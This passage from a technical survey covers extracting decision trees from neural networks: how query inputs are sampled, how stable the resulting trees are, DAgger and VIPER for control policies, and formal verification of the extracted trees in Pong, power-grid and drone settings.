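ExMT(b) had a lower error than M5 on all five problems, and a slightly lower error than the network on two. Its trees were two to nine times as large as M5's. This comparison with a direct learner is fairer than the one for ExLMT, because M5 also has linear models in its leaves. ExMT(a), which also uses M5's split criterion, did better than M5 on four of the five problems.

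On the sleep data, every ExMT(a) tree was a single linear regression with almost the same error as the network. The trees' predictions typically differed from the network's by about 0.3 hours of sleep, so the network had learned something close to a linear formula. ExMT(b) used about 15 nodes and was no more accurate.

Dancey reports that both versions were significantly better than M5 in signed-rank tests. But with only five data sets, a two-sided signed-rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, even if one method wins every time. Three of the fifteen published fidelity errors are also identical to figures in the table of prediction errors, so the fidelity results need checking.

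Dancey also ran ExMT(b) on the sine-wave problem from the ANN-DT study. It explained 92% of the variance, compared with 82.3% for the better version of ANN-DT and 61% for M5. The network in the same table explained only 86.1%. An extracted tree can be more accurate than its network, but Dancey may have queried a better network than Schmitz and colleagues did, in which case the linear leaves account for only part of the improvement over ANN-DT.

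## Deciding where to sample when the oracle is a modern network, 2017 to 2026

When extra queries lowered fidelity, Craven and Dancey both blamed generators that ignored relationships between features. Several papers since 2017 have addressed the remaining questions of which inputs the network should label and how many are needed before the tree stops varying with the random sample.

### The input distribution decides the tree

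Training does not determine a network's outputs on inputs that could never occur, so those outputs are largely arbitrary. A tree learner still gives them the same weight as any others.

Suppose a lender records three yes/no features: whether an applicant owns a car, insures a car, and has a job. In the data, half the applicants both own and insure a car, and the other half do neither. In each half, 80% have a job. The network approves applicants who have a car and a job. It would also reject anyone who owned a car without insuring it, or insured one without owning it, although no such applicant exists.

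Trained on real applicants, CART splits on ownership or insurance, which are equivalent, and then on having a job. These two internal nodes reproduce every decision. If a generator draws the three features independently, half the query instances have an impossible combination. CART still splits first on ownership or insurance. Suppose it picks ownership. Half of the generated owners are uninsured, and the network rejects them all. At that node, a split on insurance lowers the Gini impurity by 0.32, while a split on having a job lowers it by only 0.08. A tree limited to two internal nodes therefore never splits on having a job, and it approves unemployed car owners, who make up 10% of real applicants.

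Measuring fidelity on the generated inputs would not reveal this mistake, because on those inputs the tree that ignores jobs agrees with the network 95% of the time and the better tree only 80%. Independent sampling could also change the root. If the network happened to approve the impossible applicants who have jobs, the tree would split on the job feature first, although every real applicant would get the same decision from the network as before.

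| How the inputs are generated | Impossible combinations | Two-node tree | Fidelity on real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real inputs, or a perfect joint model | 0% | Car, then job | 100% |
| Real inputs with each value flipped 10% of the time | 18% | Car, then job | 100% |
| Each feature drawn separately | 50% | Ownership and insurance | 90% |
| Uniform over all combinations | 50% | Any two of the three features (all tie) | 90% or 100% |

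The second row uses a kernel smoother, which copies real examples and changes them slightly. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) uses this flipping rate for yes/no features and adds random noise to continuous ones. The smoother still produces some impossible applicants, but too few to mislead CART in this example.

Unlabelled real inputs avoid the problem, and Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, recommend them when they are plentiful and otherwise suggest a learned generator. One example is a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce inputs that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Such a generator can capture complicated dependencies, but it has to learn them from the same limited data and may leave out rare groups.

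*Approximation trees*, the 2024 journal version of a paper discussed below, lets the user choose the sampling distribution, which may cover every possible input or concentrate on inputs resembling one patient. Someone checking how a network would treat unusual applicants, for example, needs to query it on unusual inputs rather than stay close to the data. The resulting tree describes the network's behaviour on those inputs and may have lower fidelity on ordinary ones.

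### Sampling from a Gaussian mixture

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, combine a joint model of the inputs with TREPAN's fresh queries at every node. They fit a mixture of $K$ Gaussian distributions to the training inputs:

$$p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \phi_j \prod_{i=1}^{d} \mathcal{N}(x_i;\,\mu_{ji},\sigma_{ji}) .$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the weight of component $j$, and $\mu_{ji}$ and $\sigma_{ji}$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $i$ within it. The features are independent within a component, but the mixture can represent dependence between them. One component might describe young patients with low blood pressure and another older patients with high blood pressure, so a random draw rarely produces a young patient with high blood pressure. With a single component, the model would draw each feature independently.

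This form also makes it easy to draw inputs that reach a particular node. With single-feature splits, the path constraints reduce to one range $s_i < x_i \le t_i$ for each feature. The algorithm reweights each component by the probability that its draws meet the constraints,

$$\phi'_j \propto \phi_j \prod_{i=1}^{d}\big[F_{ji}(t_i) - F_{ji}(s_i)\big],$$

where $F_{ji}(t)$ is the share of component $j$'s draws in which feature $i$ is at most $t$. The algorithm then picks a component with the new weights and draws each feature from that component's normal distribution, cut off at the ends of the range.

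Suppose two components have equal weight, with ages averaging 30 (standard deviation 5) and 60 (standard deviation 10). At a node that requires an age above 40, 2.3% of draws from the younger component qualify and 97.7% from the older one. These percentages also become the components' weights at the node. The algorithm therefore draws blood pressure almost entirely from the older component, although the path doesn't test blood pressure. It discards no draws, and they follow the mixture's conditional distribution exactly, unlike draws from TREPAN's procedure for m-of-n splits.

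The tree starts as a single leaf. For each leaf, the algorithm draws $n$ inputs, has the network label them, and looks for the single-feature split with the largest decrease in Gini impurity, as CART would. It multiplies each decrease by the probability of reaching that leaf, splits the leaf with the largest product, and repeats this until the tree reaches its maximum size.

### What convergence guarantees

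With unlimited samples, every choice would use the true probabilities under the mixture. Bastani and colleagues call the result the exact greedy tree, $T^*$. They prove that the tree $\hat T$ grown from $n$ samples per node converges to it. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is an $n$ for which

$$\Pr\!\left[\;\Pr_{x\sim p}\big(\hat T(x) = T^*(x)\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon\;\right] \ge 1-\delta .$$

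The inner probability is over inputs and the outer one over the samples used to grow the tree. The proof assumes that the input density is continuous and bounded and covers a limited range, which requires cutting off the tails of the mixture. It also assumes that no two splits tie for best at any node.

The theorem compares the extracted tree with $T^*$, and the network enters the inequality only as the source of the labels. If $T^*$ imitates the network poorly, more samples only bring the extracted tree closer to that poor imitation. For example, a staircase with 16 leaves disagrees with the diagonal boundary described earlier on about 3% of inputs, regardless of the number of samples.

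Because the search is greedy, a different tree of the same size may match the network better than $T^*$ does. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe greedy tree induction as a heuristic whose results can be compared with known optima, at least on small problems. The guarantee also holds only for inputs drawn from the fitted mixture. In the lending example, a procedure that used a one-component model would become more certain to return the tree that ignores jobs as $n$ grew. The theorem also doesn't include a bound on how large $n$ has to be.

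### How much the new inputs helped

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with CART on several data sets. According to *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, their shorter paper of the same year, CART learned from the training inputs with the oracle's labels, and both trees could have at most 31 nodes, so the comparison is a fairly direct test of the new query instances. The table gives the results for neural networks. For classification, it shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 when the tree matches all the network's predictions. For regression, it shows the mean squared difference from the network's output, so lower is better.

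| Data set (examples) | Measure | With new query instances | CART on relabelled training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (569) | F1 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology (366) | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer (97) | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Wine origin (178) | F1 | 0.913 | 0.905 |
| Car fuel economy (398) | Squared difference | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades (382) | Squared difference | 4.27 | 5.10 |

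The new instances helped on all six problems, but the F1 scores rose by less than 0.02 on average. In Dancey's results, too, relabelling accounted for most of the gain in fidelity. The published tables give no margins of error, and a difference of 0.007 on a test set drawn from 569 patients could easily be chance.

Some networks were also hard to imitate even with good sampling. On the student grades, the squared difference between tree and network was 4.27, while the network's own squared error was 6.60. The difference was only 0.40 when the oracle was a random forest. On the dermatology data, however, the tree matched the network better than it matched the forest (0.997 against 0.970).

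In the shorter paper, Bastani and colleagues also tested whether extracted trees reveal a known fault. They trained random forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included a feature that leaked the answer, the time until the cancer returned. They extracted a seven-node tree in each of ten runs. The leaked feature appeared in all ten trees and was at the root of six.

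They also used the trees to compare good and bad neural networks on the wine data. Five of the ten networks had F1 scores of at least 0.955, and the other five scored at most 0.741. A feature labelled "chlorides" appeared near the top of the trees almost only for the bad networks. However, the feature names may be mixed up, because the paper reports thresholds for "alcohol" of between 574 and 1,000, which cannot be percentages.

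### When two splits nearly tie

To measure how similar the trees were across repeated extractions, Bastani and colleagues also extracted ten trees from the same random forest for diabetes risk and checked how often corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 samples per node, 52% of the nodes matched, rising to 67% with 20,000. For Breiman and Shang's method, using the same mixture, the figures were 22% and 25%. Sampling at every node clearly helped, but a third of the nodes still differed between runs even with 20,000 samples.

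Near-ties between splits are the likely cause. Suppose one split lowers the Gini impurity by 0.002 more than another, and the estimated difference has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 instances, the standard error is 0.0063, about three times the difference. The split that scores better would then differ between two independent samples 47% of the time. A change at the root can alter the whole tree below it, because each branch then contains different inputs.

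Zhou, Xu and Hooker trained a random forest on 961 mammograms and repeatedly selected a small tree to imitate it, using 1,000 generated instances each time. The tree's first split tested whether the tumour had an irregular shape in at least 64 of 100 runs, and whether it had a well-defined margin in at least 27. A doctor who saw only one of these trees might conclude that its first split was the forest's main criterion, even though the choice between the two was partly random.

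### Drawing more inputs until the split is clear

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, turn this into a question of sample size. At each node, their algorithm generates an initial sample, finds the best split, and estimates the chance that a fresh sample would prefer a rival. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the observed gap in Gini decrease between the two, and $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ its standard error. The chance that a new sample of the same size reverses their order is approximately

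$$p = 1 - \Phi(z_p), \qquad z_p = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\hat\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma} .$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and the $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both samples vary. The algorithm adds up these probabilities for all the rivals, which gives an upper bound on the chance of choosing any other split. If the total is below a limit $\alpha$, it accepts the split. Otherwise, it increases the sample to about

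$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2$$

and tests again, where $z_\alpha$ is the value a normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$.

With a gap of 0.002, a $\sigma$ of 0.2 and 1,000 instances, $z_p$ is 0.22 and the chance of a reversal is 41%. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and a single rival, the required sample is about 33,000 instances. A gap one quarter as large would need 16 times as many, or over 500,000. An exact tie would need an infinite sample, so the algorithm stops at a cap and takes the current leader. It considers only thresholds midway between values in the original data, to limit the number of rivals.

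In their main experiments, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker used random forests of 200 trees as oracles and capped sampling at 500,000 instances per node. They extracted 100 trees from each forest, with up to five splits on any path. For comparison, they also grew trees from a fixed set of generated instances nine times as large as the training set.

| Data set | Different trees in 100 runs, fixed sample | Different trees in 100 runs, adaptive sample | Runs giving the most common adaptive tree |
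|---|---|---|---|
| Depression screening | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Car evaluation | 70 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Cardiotocography | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |

A fixed sample of ordinary size almost never produced the same tree twice. The adaptive method did much better, but it could need up to 15.5 million queries for a tree with 31 internal nodes, while the fixed samples had about 3,000 to 28,000 instances. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker expect a fixed sample to do about as well if it is large enough to give every node as many instances as the adaptive method does. The experiment therefore shows the value of a very large sample more clearly than the value of the test. The test's practical benefit is that it tells the user when to stop sampling.

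The limit $\alpha$ applies to each split, so it gives only a weak guarantee for a whole tree. If each of 31 splits independently had a 90% chance of being repeated, all of them would be repeated only 4% of the time. On most data sets, the whole tree was repeated far more often, because the test is conservative.

Stability did not improve fidelity. On most of the data sets, the adaptive trees, the fixed-sample trees and trees grown by CART all agreed with the forest about 80% of the time. The 2024 version reports that raising the cap did not change accuracy or fidelity. This is expected with near-ties, since two splits that separate the classes almost equally well usually lead to trees of similar quality. The extra queries therefore help someone who wants to explain the network by pointing to the first split, but not someone who only wants predictions.

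Nearly all of these results are for random forests. *Approximation trees* also reports one small test on a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units, trained on breast cancer data. Raising the cap from 5,000 to 50,000 again reduced the number of different trees. Even the fixed-sample trees were slightly more stable than with a forest, which the paper attributes to the network's class probabilities being close to 0 or 1 on this easy problem. The algorithm's test of whether to split a leaf again is harder to transfer to networks because it requires an estimate of the oracle's uncertainty. Such estimates exist for forests, but a standard network does not provide one.

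### Testing whole trees instead of single splits

Zhou, Xu and Hooker later applied the same reasoning to complete models. They generate 100 samples, grow a small tree from each, and group the trees by the features they use at each node, ignoring thresholds. They then test whether a fresh sample would favour a tree from another group. If so, they enlarge the sample, up to 100,000 instances.

With trees of depth three, the share of runs that produced the most common structure rose from 44% to 100% on the mammography data, and from 11% to 94% on a breast cancer data set with 30 features. Approximation Trees, with the same cap of 100,000, produced its most common structure in 80% of runs on the mammography data and 14% on the breast cancer data. Zhou, Xu and Hooker suspect that testing splits one after another controls the overall error less well, because each split depends on those above it.

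The advantage disappears in larger trees. On the breast cancer data, their method no longer made the structure more stable at a depth of seven, because too many different trees matched the forest almost equally well. The features in this dataset include a tumour's radius, perimeter and area, which carry nearly the same information.

Drawing features independently can break such ties, since it produces tumours with a large radius and a small area. Zhou, Xu and Hooker found that this made trees more stable at depth three, but that stability was similar or slightly worse at greater depths. They warn that the differences this exposes may lie in feature combinations that are unlikely in practice, so a tree can become more reproducible by depending on the oracle's arbitrary answers.

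Even a perfectly stable tree may give a false impression of certainty. If splitting on irregular shape is only slightly better than splitting on a well-defined margin, the procedure will choose irregular shape every time, and the reader will never see how close the alternative was. Both methods also hold the oracle fixed. Training the network again on slightly different data could give another tree, and more queries to the original network cannot measure that variation.

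### Images and text

All these samplers assume a table in which each column means something. An image has thousands of pixels, and moving a handwritten digit slightly to the left changes many of them without changing the digit, so a split on one pixel's brightness explains very little. Drawing pixels independently is even worse because it produces noise that doesn't look like any digit, but the network would still classify it as one.

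Frosst and Hinton replace single-pixel splits with learned filters. Each internal node computes a weighted sum of all the pixels and sends the image right with probability

$$p_i(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x\cdot w_i + b_i)}} ,$$

where $w_i$ holds the node's weights and $b_i$ is a constant. They choose the size of the tree in advance and adjust all the nodes together by gradient descent, instead of choosing splits greedily. The prediction comes from the leaf with the highest probability.

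On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a tree of depth eight trained on the true labels reached at most 94.45% accuracy. Training on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predicted probabilities raised this to 96.76%, closing 49% of the gap to the network's 99.21%. On a data set of letters described by numerical measurements, the tree improved from 78.0% to 81.0%, closing only 17% of the gap to a group of networks. These experiments reused the training inputs, so they measure the benefit of the networks' predictions, not the benefit of querying new instances. Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity.

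The filters can be displayed as images. One node distinguishes 3 from 8 using the two places where extra strokes would close the open side of the 3. But each filter has 784 weights, one for each pixel, and an explanation can involve eight filters, which makes it far more complex than a test such as "age below 50".

Another option is to change the features. LIME, a 2016 method that explains one prediction at a time, represents an input by which of its recognisable parts are present, such as words in a sentence or patches of an image. A tree can split on the same features, so a node might test whether the patch containing a dog's ear is present. To query the network, a program removes the parts marked absent and submits the rest. The sampling problem remains in a different form, because a photograph with grey patches or a sentence with missing words may be unlike anything in the network's training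 data.

For text, researchers can avoid ungrammatical sentences by using templates. They choose a few named features, such as a person's occupation and country, and a program inserts the values into a fixed sentence. A study of the language model BERT, discussed two sections below, extracts trees this way. Each split has a plain meaning, but the tree describes the network's behaviour only on sentences that fit the template.

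### Sampling around one case, and letting a language model choose the queries

Recent work often trains a surrogate to imitate the oracle only near one input. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, cite several methods that generate plausible data around an input and train a tree on them. Their own program starts from a finished tree and answers questions about it, such as what would have to change for a different prediction. They point out that the program's answers apply to the original model only if the tree has high fidelity, which they have to assume.

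*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces LIME's linear model with a neural decision tree and measures fidelity on altered copies of the chosen input. *S-LIME* (2021) shows that random sampling also makes LIME's explanations change between runs, and uses a test similar to that of Approximation Trees to decide how many samples to draw.

The local methods make fidelity figures harder to compare. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, finds that some studies measure local fidelity on inputs near the instance and others on synthetic neighbours. Comparing two generators fairly requires testing the trees from both on the same held-out real inputs.

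*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) reports a blinded test in which a large language model chose the queries. The language model could submit inputs to 32 clinical models that predicted death or dependency, some with planted flaws. It could also run calculations, but it could not inspect the models. A typical run took 16 minutes and 12 tool calls. The language model then built a surrogate for each clinical model, and an analyst also built surrogates for comparison.

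The language model's surrogates were closer to the originals than the analyst's in 29 of the 32 cases. Their average difference from the original was 0.126 in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of the outcome, compared with 0.186 for the analyst's. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate, with an average difference of 0.269, although the researchers had expected tree models to be harder. With a difference that large, a surrogate could predict a risk of about 25% for a patient whose risk is 20% according to the original.

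These figures measure predicted risks, so they are not comparable with the fidelities of trees that predict classes. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the choice of queries, because the language model and the analyst may have built different kinds of surrogate. A direct test would train the same tree learner on both sets of queries, with the same number of labels and maximum tree size.

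## Trees extracted from neural control policies, 2018 to 2026

A policy maps the state of a system to an action. In cart-pole, a standard test problem, each action pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged to it. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Reinforcement learning often trains a neural network as the policy. A tree can imitate the network by treating each action as a class, as Craven's tree did for the elevator controller.

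In control, unlike in diagnosis, each prediction affects the next input. If a tree balancing a pole on a cart pushes the cart the wrong way, the pole may tilt further than it ever did under the network's control. A tree trained only on states recorded under the network's control has no labelled examples of such a tilt, so it may make the tilt worse.

A tree with high fidelity can still make many errors over a long task. Suppose the tree disagrees with the network in 1% of states, independently at each step. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one disagreement is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. On average, the tree makes one wrong move in those 100 steps if it recovers immediately from each mistake, but about 37 if it never recovers from its first. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the worst case in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.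 If a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states its teacher visits, and the cost per step is at most 1, its errors can increase the total cost over $T$ steps by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the added cost.

### Querying the network in the states the tree reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's solution is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Applied to a network and a tree, its simplest version works as follows.

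1. Run the network, and record the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. Train a tree on these examples.
3. Run the tree, and record the states it reaches.
4. Query the network for the action it would have taken in each of those states.
5. Add the answers to all the earlier examples, and train a new tree.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, then return the tree that does best in validation.

Step 4 is a batch of membership queries. The inputs come from running the system, so DAgger doesn't need to estimate their distribution and avoids the impossible combinations of input values that caused problems for TREPAN on telephone faults. But it does need a simulator, or a real system where it is safe to run an unfinished tree. The first trees may also reach states that better trees never would, so DAgger can let the network take some of the actions in early rounds.

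The benefit depends on how much harm one wrong action does. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action adds to the total cost if the network takes over immediately afterwards. A tree that disagrees with the network in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states that *it* reaches adds at most $uT\varepsilon$ to the total cost over $T$ steps. With 100 steps, 1% disagreement and a $u$ of 5, this bound is 5, compared with 100 from the earlier formula. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy that disagrees with its teacher about as rarely as the best policy of its kind does on the collected states. But the proof requires a learner whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight, and CART has no such guarantee.

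DAgger's extra queries are useful in practice. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear models and tiny networks, to imitate larger networks. Policies trained only on states the large network had visited scored lower than those trained with DAgger, both on simple control tasks and on simulated robots. The small policies almost always matched the large networks on the simple tasks, but fell short on average on the robots and on Atari games. DAgger is still used as a first step towards other explanations. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses it to extract a tree and then describes the agent's behaviour based on that tree.

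### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although many are harmless. When the ball in a game of Pong is far away, almost any movement of the paddle will do. When it is about to pass the paddle, one wrong move loses the point. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use this difference in an algorithm called VIPER. It relies on $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the network from then on. If $V(s)$ is the expected reward when the network also chooses the first action, the weight of a state is

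$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a) .$$

Suppose the actions available in one state are worth between 9.9 and 10, and those in another are worth between 2 and 10. The weights are 0.1 and 8, so the second state counts 80 times as much.

Like DAgger, VIPER begins each round by running the current tree and querying the network. It then samples a new training set from all the examples so far, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and CART learns an ordinary tree from it. After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in validation. For Pong, it ran 80 rounds of ten games each.

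VIPER needs more than membership queries, because it also uses the values of the actions. Some networks output these values directly. For networks that output a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A state's weight is a rough measure of risk, because it compares the best action only with the worst. A state with three actions worth 10, 10 and 2 gets a weight of 8 even if the tree confuses only the two good ones.

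Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which the policy that agrees with the network more often earns less reward. For example, with a limit of 300 steps, a corridor could have a reward of 300 down a side turning near its left end and a reward of 299.5 at its right end. The network walks left and takes the turning. A policy that always walks left disagrees with the network only at the turning, so it earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but earns 299.5. Weighting each state by the reward that a mistake there would lose ranks the two policies correctly.

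The main results were as follows. Tree size here includes the leaves.

| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward | All nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 200 (maximum) | 200 | 3 |
| Toy version of Pong | 250 (maximum) | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 (maximum) | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The Pong network took images as input, while the tree took a short list of measurements, such as the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle. Without these measurements, the tree would have had to split on single pixels. The half-cheetah tree is far too large to read, and *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VIPER as poorly suited to continuous control and high-dimensional states.

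On Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues also recorded the size of the smallest tree that reached a given score. For a score of 0, VIPER needed 31 nodes and DAgger needed 127. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 and DAgger 3,459. For a perfect 21, VIPER needed 769, about six times as many as for 20, and DAgger needed 7,967.

Later evidence on the weighting is mixed. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) tuned VIPER on four tasks, and the best settings included weighting on only two. Kohler and colleagues got their best results on Atari games with weighting, but they did few runs. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) found that weighting gave no gain over DAgger for trees small enough to interpret. The saving on Pong may therefore depend on the fact that a few moments decide each point in that game.

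### Trees that a program can check

VIPER's main purpose was verification, which means proving that a controller has a stated property in every case the proof covers. Test runs cannot do this because they sample only some of the starting states. A tree with single-feature splits divides the state space into boxes and takes one fixed action in each, so a program can analyze each box with simple inequalities. Readability matters little for this purpose, because a program can easily check a tree with hundreds of nodes that a person would find hard to read.

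In the toy version of Pong, a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the paddle, controlled by the tree, never misses the ball. They only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again. They wrote the ball's movement and the tree's decisions as one logical formula and used the Z3 solver to search for a starting state from which the ball would not return in time.

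The Z3 solver found a case in which the decision tree could lose at Pong, although the tree had earned a perfect score in 50 test games. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed the tree by adding a node at the top that chose a safer action in this situation. Lengthening the paddle from eight units to nine also worked. After either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

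The proof applies only to the tree, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the tree as the controller. The original network did not fail from that particular starting state, but whether it would fail from others is unknown.

Proofs also depend on the model of the system. For cart-pole, Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the physics. A perfect reward did not guarantee that the system would settle at its target, a property called stability. Neither the network nor its extracted tree was stable, since the reward only required the pole not to fall too far. Bastani and colleagues had to extract another tree, with linear formulas in its leaves, from a conventional controller designed to be stable.

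For Atari Pong they had no model of the game, so they did a simpler check of how far the measurements could change before the tree chose a different action. This took less than three seconds for each of five states. On a neural network trained for comparison, the specialised program Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The larger DAgger tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state, so size still affects checking time.

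### A power-grid tree that outperforms its network

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, June 2026) extracts a tree from a network that manages a simulated grid of 14 substations and 20 lines. When lines approach their limits, the network can choose from 219 actions, most of which change how equipment is connected inside a substation. A test episode lasts up to three weeks, in five-minute steps.

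Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit, and ran no DAgger rounds. For each state, they stored three actions sampled according to the network's probabilities. They then trained a decision tree with at most 100 leaves and a random forest of 100 trees, and tested both on 100 new episodes.

| Controller | All nodes | Agreement with network's top action | Mean reward | Episodes lasting three weeks |
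|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | – | – | 1,821 | 3 |
| Network | – | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Decision tree (depth 18) | 199 | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Random forest | 190,628 | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |

The forest agreed with the network less often, which is surprising because it can represent much more complicated policies. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the random labels are the likely reason. If the network gives one action a probability of 60% and another 40%, the less likely action gets the majority in three draws 35% of the time. A leaf that covers many similar states averages out these mislabelings, whereas a large forest can fit them. Storing the network's top action for each state would have avoided this noise and given the learner the consistent labels that usually make an oracle useful.

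The tree's 78.3% agreement with the network also needs a baseline. One leaf, which predicts a change at substation 8, holds 89.6% of the samples. If the test states are distributed in the same way, the other leaves can account for at most 10.4 points of agreement, so a policy that always chose that action would agree with the network at least 67.9% of the time, more often than the forest does. Running this policy in the simulator would show how much the rest of the tree contributes.

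Agreement with the network was a poor guide to reward, since the tree and the forest differed by 15 points in agreement but earned almost the same reward. Both earned about 23% more than the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the tree did better because the network was only partly trained and still chose some actions at random, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. They also give the tree's focus on stressed states and its use of discrete features as possible reasons. Testing the network with its top action at every step would show how much of the difference comes from randomness.

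Shuffling one feature at a time showed that the network depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree depended mainly on how the equipment was connected. The tree's first split tests the connection of a single element. Engineers can check a rule like that, but it explains the tree's decisions rather than the network's. In one episode, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds did no formal verification, and they recommend independent safety checks before anyone uses such a tree on a real grid.

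### Drone trees too large to read

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (June 2026), Farooq and Iqbal extracted trees mainly so that a program could check them. In their main experiment, five simulated drones have 200 steps to search a 20 by 20 grid for three fixed targets. Each drone can send its neighbours one of 128 message codes, and its network chooses a move using its own observations and the messages it receives.

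CART learned a tree for each drone from 100,000 state-action pairs. At depth 15, the trees had about 1,800 internal nodes and agreed with the networks on 97.9% of held-out examples. At depth 20, they had about 4,200 internal nodes and agreed on 98.3%, a gain of only 0.4 points. The choice of features mattered much more than depth. With the 14 raw observations, agreement at depth 15 was 78.2%. The other 19.7 points came from features that Farooq and Iqbal designed, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received.

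If a drone's tree agrees with its network on 97.9% of steps and disagreements are independent, the two would differ at least once in 98.6% of 200-step episodes. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the network's probability of an unsafe event exceeds the tree's by at most the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. For the drone, this bound is $200 \times 0.021 = 4.2$, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

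They translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems with random behaviour. The model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The calculated chance of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The model failed the requirements that the drones capture all three targets at least half the time (the result was 43.8%) and that they divide up their roles (68.8%, with 75% required).

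These are exact calculations on an approximate model. To keep the problem manageable, Farooq and Iqbal checked drones in pairs and added up the collision risks. Other drones in the model move according to frequencies observed in 1,000 runs, and each tree sometimes takes a random action, depending on how reliable the leaf is. They do not claim that the results are guaranteed limits, even for the trees.

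To check whether the results also apply to the networks, they simulated 10,000 episodes with the networks in control. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of episodes, and the figures for the three safety requirements they compared were within 0.6 points of the model's. The networks captured all the targets in 48.2% of episodes, 4.4 points above the model's figure. This simulation is more direct evidence of the networks' safety than the calculation with PRISM, which would be more valuable if the trees themselves flew the drones.

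The networks' task performance is uncertain. Farooq and Iqbal report a success rate of 73.8% and describe mission success as capturing all the targets, but the rate for capturing all the targets within the simulation's 200-step limit is 48.2%. They do not explain the difference.

One proposal is to extract small parts of a tree, each with only 8 to 15 nodes, by tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely. A human auditor can then examine one danger while the program checks the full tree.

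### VIPER and its successors

Running VIPER separately for several cooperating agents can fail because each tree is trained as if its partners were the original networks. MAVIPER, a 2022 extension, trains the trees together, which is slow. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) introduces HYDRAVIPER, which instead weights each state by how much a mistake there would hurt the whole team, then trains the trees separately. On a task where three agents must cover three targets, HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER's performance in 206 seconds instead of 21,189.

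Chen and colleagues limited the trees to a depth of four, so each had at most 15 internal nodes. On the target task, the trees' penalty was still 18% higher than the networks'. But when the trees controlled seven sets of traffic lights in a simulation of Ingolstadt, the average queue was 19.8, compared with 23.0 for the networks. Trees trained without running the student trees or weighting the states did much worse than all the VIPER variants.

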